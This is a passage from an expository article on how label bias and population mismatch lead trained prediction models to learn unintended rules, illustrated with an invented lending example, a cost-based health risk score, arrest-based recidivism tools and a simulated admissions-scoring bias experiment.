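# Label bias and population mismatch in training data, and the unintended rules that models learn from them

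## What a trained model learns, and why the usual test can miss its errors

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. Its file on each past borrower contains facts from the day of the application (income, existing debts, the branch that handled the loan) and an entry that staff made later, recording whether the borrower defaulted. The facts are the inputs and the entry is the label. During training, a computer searches for a formula that links the inputs to the label. The lender then applies the formula to new applicants, who have no label yet, and gets a prediction, usually a number between 0 and 1 that it interprets as the chance of default.

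This works well when the entries are right and the new applicants resemble the old borrowers. If staff have recorded defaults wrongly in some systematic way, the files have label bias. If the lender starts to score people unlike those in its files, there is a population mismatch. In either case, the model can learn a rule its designer didn't want and still do well on the standard quality check.

### What training aims at

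The loss is a measure of how wrong a prediction is, often the squared difference between the label and the prediction. If the model gives a borrower a 0.3 chance of default, the loss is 0.49 when the file lists a default (a label of 1) and 0.09 when it does not (a label of 0). Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe training as minimising the average of this loss over the recorded cases. A computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would alter the average, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats.

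Suppose that, among all past borrowers with exactly the same inputs, 12 in 100 have a default on file. The model must give them all the same number, and the number with the smallest average squared loss is their mean, 0.12. The same reasoning applies to every other combination of inputs. So with enough data and a flexible enough formula, the model approaches the conditional expectation of the label, which is the average label among cases with the same inputs. Duarte and colleagues note that this holds whatever the shape of the data, and that cross-entropy, the other usual loss for yes-or-no labels, leads to the same result.

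Now write X for the inputs, Y for the target outcome (what the designer wants to predict, here whether the borrower really fails to repay) and Y′ for the label. With squared loss and enough data, the model approaches

E[Y′ | X] in the training population,

that is, among the people whose records went into the fit. The designer wants

E[Y | X] in the deployment population,

that is, among the people whom the model will score. Two gaps separate these lines. One is the gap between Y′ and Y, which a hospital opens deliberately if it uses the cost of a patient's care as the label for how ill the patient is. The other is the gap between the two populations. The lender's files have no outcomes for the applicants it turned down, and next year's applicants may differ from past borrowers in their mix, in how many default, or in what a given income implies for repayment. Neither Y nor the deployment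 population appears anywhere in the arithmetic of training, so better optimisation closes neither gap.

Nobody specifies the rule that a trained model learns. Duarte and colleagues define machine learning by algorithms that learn from data "without being explicitly programmed". A loan officer who writes "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income" has specified a rule, and a colleague can read it and object. The designer of a trained model chooses the files, the column that serves as the label, the loss and the family of formulas, and fitting the model to the data then produces the rule. If the model favours applicants from one branch, there may be nobody who decided that it should. Somebody did choose the label column, and that choice mattered, but nobody wrote down its consequence in a form that a person could dispute beforehand.

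### Label noise and label bias

*Fair-OBNC* (2024) defines *noise* as non-systematic errors. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reserves "label bias" for a systematic mismatch that differs between groups of people. Under its formula, there is label bias if the probability that a label is correct, P(Y′ = Y), differs between one group and everyone else. This formula misses some systematic mismatches. If a lender's files overstate defaults at one branch and understate them equally often at another, both branches have the same share of correct labels, even though their errors run in opposite directions. It is safer to count any systematic difference between the label and the target outcome as label bias, whether it differs between groups or shifts everyone's labels in the same direction.

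An invented example shows how differently noise and bias behave.

1. A lender has two branches, North and South, with 1,000 past borrowers each.
2. In reality 100 borrowers defaulted at North (10%) and 200 at South (20%).
3. *Noise:* careless typing flips 5% of all entries at random, at both branches.
4. North's files now list 95 real defaults and 45 false ones, 140 in all (14%).
5. South's files list 190 real defaults and 40 false ones, 230 in all (23%).
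6. South still looks riskier, and about 1,470 borrowers per branch would separate the two as sharply as 1,000 clean records.
7. *Bias:* nobody mistypes, but South's staff rewrite failing loans as new loans, so 120 of its 200 defaults never reach the files.
8. The files list 100 defaults at North (10%) and 80 at South (8%).
9. A model that fits these files rates South's applicants as safer than North's, when their real risk is double.
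10. With 1,000 borrowers per branch there is roughly a 6% chance that luck in the sample restores the right order; with 100,000 there is practically none.

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the general formula behind these figures. For borrowers with inputs x,

P(Y′ = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) + P(false 1 | x) − P(false 0 | x),

where a false 1 is a repaid loan that the files list as a default and a false 0 is a default that they list as repaid. For South under bias this gives 20 + 0 − 12 = 8%. A larger sample pins down the left-hand side more exactly, and the left-hand side is the wrong quantity.

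The formula also shows that random errors do not cancel out. For South under noise, it gives 20 + 4 − 1 = 23%, because more repaid loans than defaults are mistyped. In general, if a share c of labels flips at random, a true probability p becomes c + (1 − 2c)p, which is closer to one half. The distortion is worst for rare outcomes. With 5% of labels flipped, a true rate of 1% becomes a learned rate of 5.9%. A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted default rate above 12% would refuse North's applicants if its model were trained on the noisy files, but accept them if it were trained on clean ones.

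Noise of this kind doesn't change the order in which a model ranks cases, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) uses this straight-line relation between noisy and clean probabilities. An accurate model of the noisy data supports the same decisions as a clean model, but it needs more training data. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, 2016) proves something similar for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. In large samples, evenly spread noise leaves the best question at each step unchanged. But *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) finds that linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates two classes with a straight boundary, almost never arrives at the right classifier under imperfect labels if the classes differ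 in size. It is therefore fair to say that noise mostly reduces precision when flexible models are used to rank people, but not when someone takes the predicted percentages at face value.

Engineers have many methods for learning from noisy labels, but these do not work for biased labels. According to *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), they assume that errors are random or depend only on the class. If errors depended only on the class, both branches would lose the same share of their defaults, say 60%. The files would then list default rates of 4% and 8%, and South would still appear riskier. The order reverses only because the branches lose different shares of their defaults.

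### Error rates, calibration and AUC

Designers usually judge a model with a held-out test. They set some records aside before training and afterwards compare the model's predictions with the labels in those records. Suppose the lender sets aside 1,000 files and flags every borrower whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off. The left half of the table shows the counts the lender can see. The right half shows the counts it would see if it knew that 60 borrowers labelled "repaid" had actually defaulted, and that the model had flagged only 5 of them.

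| | Default on file | Repaid on file | Really defaulted | Really repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 75 | 85 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 85 | 755 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 160 | 840 |

The false negative rate is the share of defaulters the model fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of repayers it wrongly flags. Measured against the outcomes on file, the false negative rate is 30% (30 of 100) and the false positive rate is 10% (90 of 900). The true positive rate, the share of defaulters the model flags, is therefore 70%. Measured against what really happened, the false positive rate hardly changes, but the false negative rate rises to 53% (85 of 160).

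A model is calibrated if 20% of the borrowers it gives a 20% risk of default do default, and the same holds for every other predicted risk. It is calibrated for a group if this is true within that group.

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a lender could halve every prediction from a well-calibrated model without changing its AUC, though the predicted risks would then be half what they should be. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also advises scepticism towards AUC because models with equal AUC can perform differently at the same false positive rate. It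 plots two such models. When the false positive rate is capped at 10%, one catches up to 80% of the positive cases and the other only 50%.

### Why the held-out test is blind to both gaps

The held-out test is designed to catch overfitting, where a model has memorised chance details of its training records and does badly on new ones, and it does this well. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes testing as using "newly generated data from the very same process", so the held-out records carry the same kind of label and come from the same population. The test therefore estimates the average loss against Y′ in the training population, while the lender needs the average loss against Y in the deployment population.

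When labels are biased, the test can favour the wrong model. In the example of the two branches, a model that predicts 8% for South is perfectly calibrated on South's held-out files, with an average squared loss of about 0.074. A model that predicts the true 20% has a loss of about 0.088 on the same files, so a designer who picks the model with the lower loss discards the correct one. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, point out that if one mechanism labelled all the data, the whole dataset contains the same systematic errors, and high test accuracy may only mean that the model has fitted those errors well. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, warn that evaluating a model against a stand-in label hides unfair results.

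The usual test can miss population mismatch for a similar reason. Duarte and colleagues give an example from particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. Training on a flawed simulation may produce a mediocre classifier, which is tolerable if the researchers know how mediocre it is. Duarte and colleagues consider it more serious when the data used to measure performance differ from the data the classifier is then applied to, because the measured error rates are then wrong.

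Li and colleagues found that testing a model against biased labels can make a growing accuracy gap between groups appear to shrink. They used United States census records from 1994, with an income above $50,000 as the label. To construct a target outcome for which this label was a biased stand-in, they switched randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women's positive rate equalled men's. They then trained a model on the recorded labels, adding records one at a time, up to 200, with a method designed to shrink the gap between the sexes. Measured against the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men and the gap was closing, but measured against the constructed target, it was less accurate for women and the gap was growing. A collection of 1,471 tweets labelled for offensive language gave a similar pattern. Because the researchers simulated the census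 target and used the label of the most biased annotator for each tweet, their results show that this reversal can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

To compare the effects of label bias and missing data, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, introduced errors into the training labels of several datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On chest X-rays, flipping 20% of women's positive labels to negative raised the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.01 to 0.09, while removing all women from the training data raised it only to 0.06. But on the census income data, removing all women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and so did flipping 20% of their positive labels. On a dataset of German borrowers, flipping 20% of the good-credit labels of people aged 25 or under raised the gap between younger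 and older borrowers from 0.07 to 0.10, well within the variation between runs, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.25.

Much of this variation has to do with how well the inputs reveal a person's group. The X-rays reveal sex almost perfectly, while the inputs in a dataset on reoffending reveal race poorly. In the reoffending data, even flipping every positive label of the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. This fits the formula E[Y′ | X]. If nothing in the inputs distinguished North from South, borrowers from both branches would share one prediction, and South's missing defaults would lower it for everyone. The gap between the branches would be smaller, but the predictions would still be wrong.

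All of these comparisons depended on a second set of labels that the researchers trusted more than the first. A lender with only its own files has no such set. Li and colleagues conclude that no one can establish label bias from the data alone, because label bias is defined relative to an outcome the data do not contain.

### Averages and small groups

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a small group, even when the labels are right and the population has not changed. Suppose the lender tests its model on 10,000 files, 500 of them from self-employed borrowers. If the model classifies 96% of the other files correctly but only 60% of the self-employed files, its overall accuracy is 94.2%, just 1.8 points lower than if it were 96% accurate for both groups.

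Training minimises average error, so it can produce such failures as readily as an average test score can hide them. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that the best model for a whole population need not be the best for each group within it. If a given income means something different for an employee than for someone self-employed, and the inputs do not record which is which, the model must give both the same prediction, which will mostly reflect employees because there are more of them.

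The obvious check is to measure error rates separately for each group, but the estimates are imprecise for small groups. If 50 of the 500 self-employed borrowers defaulted and the model missed 15, the measured false negative rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The lender can also add the group as an input or fit a separate model for it, which helps when the labels are sound. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that doing so can introduce unfairness when the labels are biased. For example, a separate model for South would reproduce South's 8%.

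## Labels that measure a substitute for what matters

The lender in the previous section could have corrected its files, because staff at the South branch knew which loans had failed. But often nobody has recorded the target outcome. Hospital databases don't record how much care a patient will need next year, and court files don't list offences that police never heard about. Designers then train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the missing one, such as the cost of care in place of illness, or arrests in place of offending.

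### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Optum as the seller, and the civil liberties group NYCLU identified it as Impact Pro.

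The algorithm took a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, detailed costs) and produced a risk score for the following year. The label was the patient's total medical spending in that following year. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

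There were good reasons to choose cost. Insurance claims record it well, and sicker patients cost more on average. The programme also existed partly to save money, so patients with high future costs might gain most from it. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools.

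Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the later spending and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score R turned out equally ill, that is, whether

E[illness | R, Black] = E[illness | R, White],

and then asked the same about cost. Costs were nearly equal. At the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm against its own label would have found little wrong with it.

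Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results at the same score. Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the difference in blood pressure alone would correspond to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

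Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other possible causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients, but their own data do not separate these causes.

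To show how the gap affected places on the programme, they simulated a correction. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used conditions recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which are unknown at enrolment. The increase therefore reflects how far the scores were from a perfect ranking by illness, and a better algorithm would achieve only part of it.

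### What a different label changed

An experiment in the same study shows more clearly how much a real model could recover. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third of the data. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

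| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but on all three outcomes the best and worst models differed by less than five percentage points. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to receive help. A designer who looked only at the differences in performance might have treated that choice as a minor technical matter.

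Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but undid little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, because little else had changed. The test compared scores and illness in existing records,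 so it did not measure how many more patients received help. NYCLU called the repair "far from a perfect solution", and at publication the researchers still hoped to build better health measures into a future version.

Other vendors took notice, and by September 2020 Milliman (2020) was testing its own risk models for the same fault on records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It reports that algorithms aimed at the wrong target were far more common in that work than algorithms that had the right target but performed badly for a group, often because the training data included too few people from that group. This is a judgement from consulting work, not a survey, and organisations that seek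 help with bias may not be typical. The playbook also says that such errors last because basic checks do not reveal them. In its hypothetical example, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" that predicts "risk", and the auditor discovers only from promotional material that the engine predicts cost.

### How the link between proxy and target can differ between groups

Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs but only $1,600 to a Black patient's. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. If a hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, Black patients will have to be sicker than White patients to qualify, even if the model predicts costs perfectly.

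Mhasawade and colleagues express this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Illness causes spending, so one arrow runs from Y to Y′. If a patient's group affects spending only by way of illness, then the group tells us nothing more about spending once we know how ill the patient is, and the proxy is unbiased in their sense. If group also affects spending by another route, such as access to doctors, the proxy is biased. With G for group, the condition for an unbiased proxy is

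P(Y′ | Y, G) = P(Y′ | Y).

Some proxies help to cause the target outcome, as high blood pressure helps to cause strokes. Blood pressure is an unbiased proxy for stroke if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke whatever their group. In general, the condition for this kind of proxy is P(Y | Y′, G) = P(Y | Y′), where Y is the outcome, Y′ is the proxy and G is the group.

One way to test a model for fairness is to check whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. When the test uses a proxy for the target outcome, its implications depend on the causal direction between the two. If the proxy is an unbiased consequence of the target outcome, groups that differ on the proxy at equal scores must also differ on the target outcome. Finding no difference on the proxy does not rule out a difference on the target outcome, because a noisy proxy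 can hide it. If the proxy is unbiased and precedes the target outcome, equality on the proxy guarantees equality on the target outcome, but a difference on the proxy does not guarantee one on the target outcome. With a biased proxy, neither guarantee holds without further assumptions.

In a simulation with a known target outcome, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on a biased proxy. The model treated both groups alike when judged by that proxy, but not when judged by the target outcome. The difference also appeared when the model was judged by either of two unbiased proxies, although it looked smaller with the noisier one. A designer who checks a model against a noisy second measure may therefore find a difference between groups but underestimate it.

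They also reanalysed synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential originals, treating chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health. When a model predicted cost without using race, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input corrected the gap in cost but widened the gap in illness. This happens because, as in the invented case, a model given patients' race learns to predict $1,600 per condition for Black patients, which lowers their scores.

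The analysis assumes that the count of chronic conditions is an unbiased measure of illness, which is doubtful. A person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. If Black patients get fewer diagnoses for the same illness, the count understates how ill they are, and the real gap is wider than the measured one.

### Arrest as a label for offending

Courts have a harder problem than hospitals, whose records at least contain an alternative to cost. American judges often decide whether to hold a person before trial partly by using a statistical estimate of the danger to the public, and developers train the tools that produce these estimates on later arrests and convictions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) criticizes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because it predicts re-arrest, and social biases distort the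 relation between offending and arrest. Criminologists have long known about this problem; *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a 1967 paper on it.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, recount two studies that had some independent measure of behaviour. In Seattle, researchers estimated from surveys and observation who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another group used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding. (Where police also patrol according to past arrests, the records can feed on themselves, a matter for the section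 on selective labels.)

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when arrest is used as a substitute for offending, an input can improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of offending. Designers don't expect this because they commonly assume that a model can ignore useless inputs, so more inputs can only help.

In one thought experiment, two people have the same arrest record, but one comes from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one.

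1. Both people have two past arrests.
2. In the heavily policed area police make an arrest for one offence in 5, and in the lightly policed area for one in 20.
3. The records therefore suggest about 10 past offences for the first person and 40 for the second.
4. People change, so suppose each will move halfway towards an overall average of 20 offences. The first will commit 15 and the second 30.
5. At the same rates of arrest, police will arrest the first person 3 times and the second 1.5 times.

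A model given the neighbourhood scores the first person twice as high as the second. This predicts arrests correctly, but the first person will commit half as many offences. A model given only the arrest record scores them equally, which is also wrong about offending but doesn't reverse the order. The difference between the models depends on step 4. If both people repeated their past behaviour, police would again arrest each of them twice, and the neighbourhood would add no information to the arrest record.

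### The condition under which an extra feature does harm

Let X be the inputs that both models use (here the arrest record), Z the extra feature (the neighbourhood), Y offending and Y′ arrest. With enough data, the simple model learns S = E[Y′ | X] and the complex model learns C = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Theorem 1 of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives the difference between their mean squared errors on the target outcome:

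E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)].

The part in brackets is the amount by which the extra feature reduces the error on arrest, and it is never negative. The last term contains a covariance, which is positive if, among people with the same record, those with higher scores from the complex model tend to offend more, and negative if they tend to offend less. If the covariance is negative or zero on average, the whole right-hand side is positive whenever the two models differ, and the complex model is worse at predicting offending. The more the feature helps to predict arrest, the larger the increase in error on offending.

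Corollary 1 turns this into a condition on the feature itself. Suppose Z is a single number and the complex model has the form f(X) + cZ, so that Z shifts every prediction at the same rate. If the two models differ, adding Z worsens predictions of the target outcome when E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero, or when

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]).

Among people with the same record, those from heavily policed areas are arrested more often but offend no more often than the others. The lender or court can use its files to calculate a feature's covariance with the proxy, but not with the target outcome Y, which the files don't record.

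A feature that is related to arrest and offending in opposite directions always does harm, but other features can do harm too. By Theorem 1, the complex model performs worse than the simple one whenever the reduction in error on the proxy exceeds twice the covariance term. In the linear case, a feature positively related to both outcomes still does harm if, among people with the same record, its covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrest.

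Adding a feature can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of offending much worse. In an appendix to their preprint, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) give equations for an artificial population in which neighbourhood affects arrest, and also affects behaviour with a strength β. The other links have a strength of 0.4, and every variable has a variance of 1. If β is zero, the equations imply that adding neighbourhood lowers the mean squared error on arrest from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error on offending from 0.98 to 1.14. That is worse than predicting the population average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.00. The signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but the model without neighbourhood predicts offending better until β reaches about 0.38.

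None of this applies if the proxy equals the target outcome plus random error unrelated to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information then never hurts, given enough data. The same is true of yes-or-no labels that flip at random in fewer than half of cases. The usual advice to include all available information is therefore sound when labels have only this kind of random error, but not when they are biased.

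### Two case studies

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. Their complex model also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded actual offending, so they simulated it, giving each person a log-odds of offending of

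−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this implies a 43% chance of offending outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is also 43% if ρ is 0, but 21% if ρ is −1.

The researchers varied ρ from −2 to 2. The simple model had the higher AUC for offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The decision to include a district therefore depends on the true value of ρ in that county. Neither this result nor the county's records provide that value, so two analysts with identical data could reasonably decide differently.

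In their other case study, which had a measured target outcome, they returned to the synthetic patient records and trained two models to predict cost. The complex model had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model had 128, all describing current health. They defined high-need patients as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, the simple model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending has the same role here as the neighbourhood, since it predicts future spending well for reasons that have little to do with illness.

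This is better evidence than the felony data, because nobody had to invent the outcome. But the records are synthetic, and the experiment removed 22 inputs at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Removing inputs is also a weaker remedy than changing the label. A hospital that can measure chronic diseases well enough to run this test could train the model to predict them instead.

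### When a proxy is good enough

Designers may have no label except a proxy, and refusing every imperfect label would then mean predicting nothing. Whether a label is good enough depends partly on what the prediction is for. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to know cost, so cost is the target outcome. Even illness is a proxy when a hospital wants to know who would benefit from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, because estimating each patient's benefit directly is much harder.

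For a yes-or-no outcome, it is possible to write down a condition under which a proxy is safe for ranking people. Suppose police arrest a share b of offenders and a share a of non-offenders, and nothing in the inputs changes either share. Then

P(Y′ = 1 | X) = a + (b − a) P(Y = 1 | X).

As with random flips, a model trained on arrests can still rank defendants correctly by risk, but its percentages will be wrong. The ranking is correct if offenders are more likely to be arrested than non-offenders and each group's chance of arrest is the same everywhere. If police caught one offender in five everywhere and never arrested anyone else, every score would be a fifth of the true risk, and a court could still pick out the riskiest tenth of defendants. But an offender's chance of arrest depends on neighbourhood, so the ranking can be wrong too. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model does not fully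 fix this, because the arrest record already reflects where a person lives.

Proxy data alone cannot confirm that the shares are constant. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to decide which features to keep. If that is impossible, they recommend simulating the target outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the decision changes. If a feature helps under all of them, the analyst doesn't need to know which assumption is correct. They advise particular caution with features that have no direct bearing on the risk.

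Designers can sometimes choose a label that depends less on how closely people are watched. *Man and machine* (2026) places more confidence in studies of missed court appearances or parole violations than in studies of re-arrest, because re-arrest depends more on police resources. But a person who misses a hearing may be no danger to anyone, so a tool trained on failure to appear predicts something other than risk to public safety.

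*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes the more modest check of whether a model predicts an acceptable proxy better than one that nobody would accept. Its COMPAS example compares how well the scores predict re-arrest within two years with how well they predict being under 25. A tool that failed this check would do little more than flag young people. Passing is weak reassurance, however, because re-arrest is itself a debatable proxy, as the authors stress.

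Choosing a label can be hard even when several are available. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies predictions of whether patients will recover brain function after cardiac arrest, where the true outcome is sometimes missing and experts may disagree. Each method of filling in or combining the labels relies on assumptions that designers cannot check or that fail in practice, and different methods can score equally well on established performance measures. The paper concludes that there may be no principled way to choose among them.

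A more hopeful statistical approach is to combine labels instead of choosing one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses at least three error-prone labels for each case, for instance from different language models, to correct later statistical analyses without any verified labels. Counting the unknowns shows why three is a natural minimum for yes-or-no labels. Three labels have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If the labels' errors are independent among cases with the same true answer, there are also seven unknowns: how common the outcome is, and two error rates for each label. Two labels give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

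The assumption that labels have independent errors is much easier to defend for some sets of labels than for others. In the hospital data, total cost, avoidable cost and diagnosed conditions can all be too low for a patient who cannot get to a doctor. The labels would then agree partly because they share an error, and a method that assumed independence would wrongly count that agreement as evidence of good health. Mhasawade and colleagues likewise need at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and they leave open what to do without one.

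## Labels that record human judgements about people

A hospital bill or an arrest at least records an event. Employers, universities and clinics often have only a record of what somebody thought, such as a manager's decision to hire, an admissions officer's score or the grade a radiologist gave an X-ray. Designers train models on these judgements because the target outcome is hard to define, let alone record. "Success" in a job can mean many things, and an employer observes it only in the people it hired. (Welfare agencies train fraud models on caseworkers' findings in much the same way, and chatbot developers use raters' preferences.)

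If the label Y′ is a past rating, E[Y′ | X] is the average rating that evaluators gave to people with inputs X. The model predicts this average, which reflects the applicants' quality only as far as the evaluators judged it correctly. Random errors in numerical scores average out, but a prejudice that the evaluators share remains. If every reader at a university took a point off women's applications, and the inputs reveal which applicants are women, the model takes off the point too.

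### An experiment with a bias of known size

In real decisions it is hard to measure how much prejudice a model inherits, because nobody knows what fair evaluators would have decided. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, got round this by adding the prejudice themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20 points, and most applicants had between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the target outcome Y and constructed a biased label from them:

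Y′ = Y + Z for men, and Y′ = Y − Z for women.

The researchers drew Z at random for each applicant from a bell curve with mean b and standard deviation 1, and varied b from 0 to 2.5. At b = 1, men gain a point on average and women lose one, which adds two points to the gap between them.

Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. The researchers turned these into inputs with a commercial text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They kept 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document and added some structured data. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields, since a university probably couldn't legally use them. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the score as a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights.

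### Correspondence experiments

Social scientists measure discrimination with correspondence experiments, also called audit studies, in which they send evaluators applications that are nearly identical except for signs of the applicant's group. Isley and colleagues describe an early one in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out job applications that differed only in the name. Applicants named Lakisha or Jamal got significantly fewer callbacks than applicants named Emily or Greg.

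The same experiment is easier with an algorithm, because a researcher can run it on both versions of every file. Let T(X, m) be an application rewritten to look like a man's and T(X, f) the same application rewritten to look like a woman's. For a model h, Isley and colleagues define

bias(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))],

the average number of points an applicant gains by looking male. A negative value means that looking female helps.

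To produce the two versions, the researchers had a language model mark every pronoun, title, family role and single-sex organisation that referred to the applicant. They told it not to mark words merely associated with one sex, such as "nursing" or "engineering". A second model searched for anything the first had missed. The researchers then filled in male or female terms and gave each applicant the name of a randomly chosen past applicant from the same country.

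### How the bias passes from the labels to the model

Three quantities are enough to work out what an ideal model will do. Let μ(x) be its prediction when it is trained on the true scores, ν(x) its prediction when it is trained on the biased ones, and π(x) the probability that an applicant with inputs x is a man. The biased label adds b to men's scores on average and subtracts b from women's, so

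ν(x) = μ(x) + b π(x) − b (1 − π(x)).

An application that is certainly a man's gains b points, and one that is certainly a woman's loses b. An application that could equally well be either gains nothing. Subtracting the prediction for the female version from the prediction for the male version, and averaging over all applicants, gives

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + 2b × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))].

The expectation on the right measures how far the rewriting changes an applicant's apparent probability of being a man. The researchers estimated it at 0.912, close to the maximum of 1. They estimated bias(μ), the bias of a model trained on the true scores, at −0.67. Therefore

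bias(ν) = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

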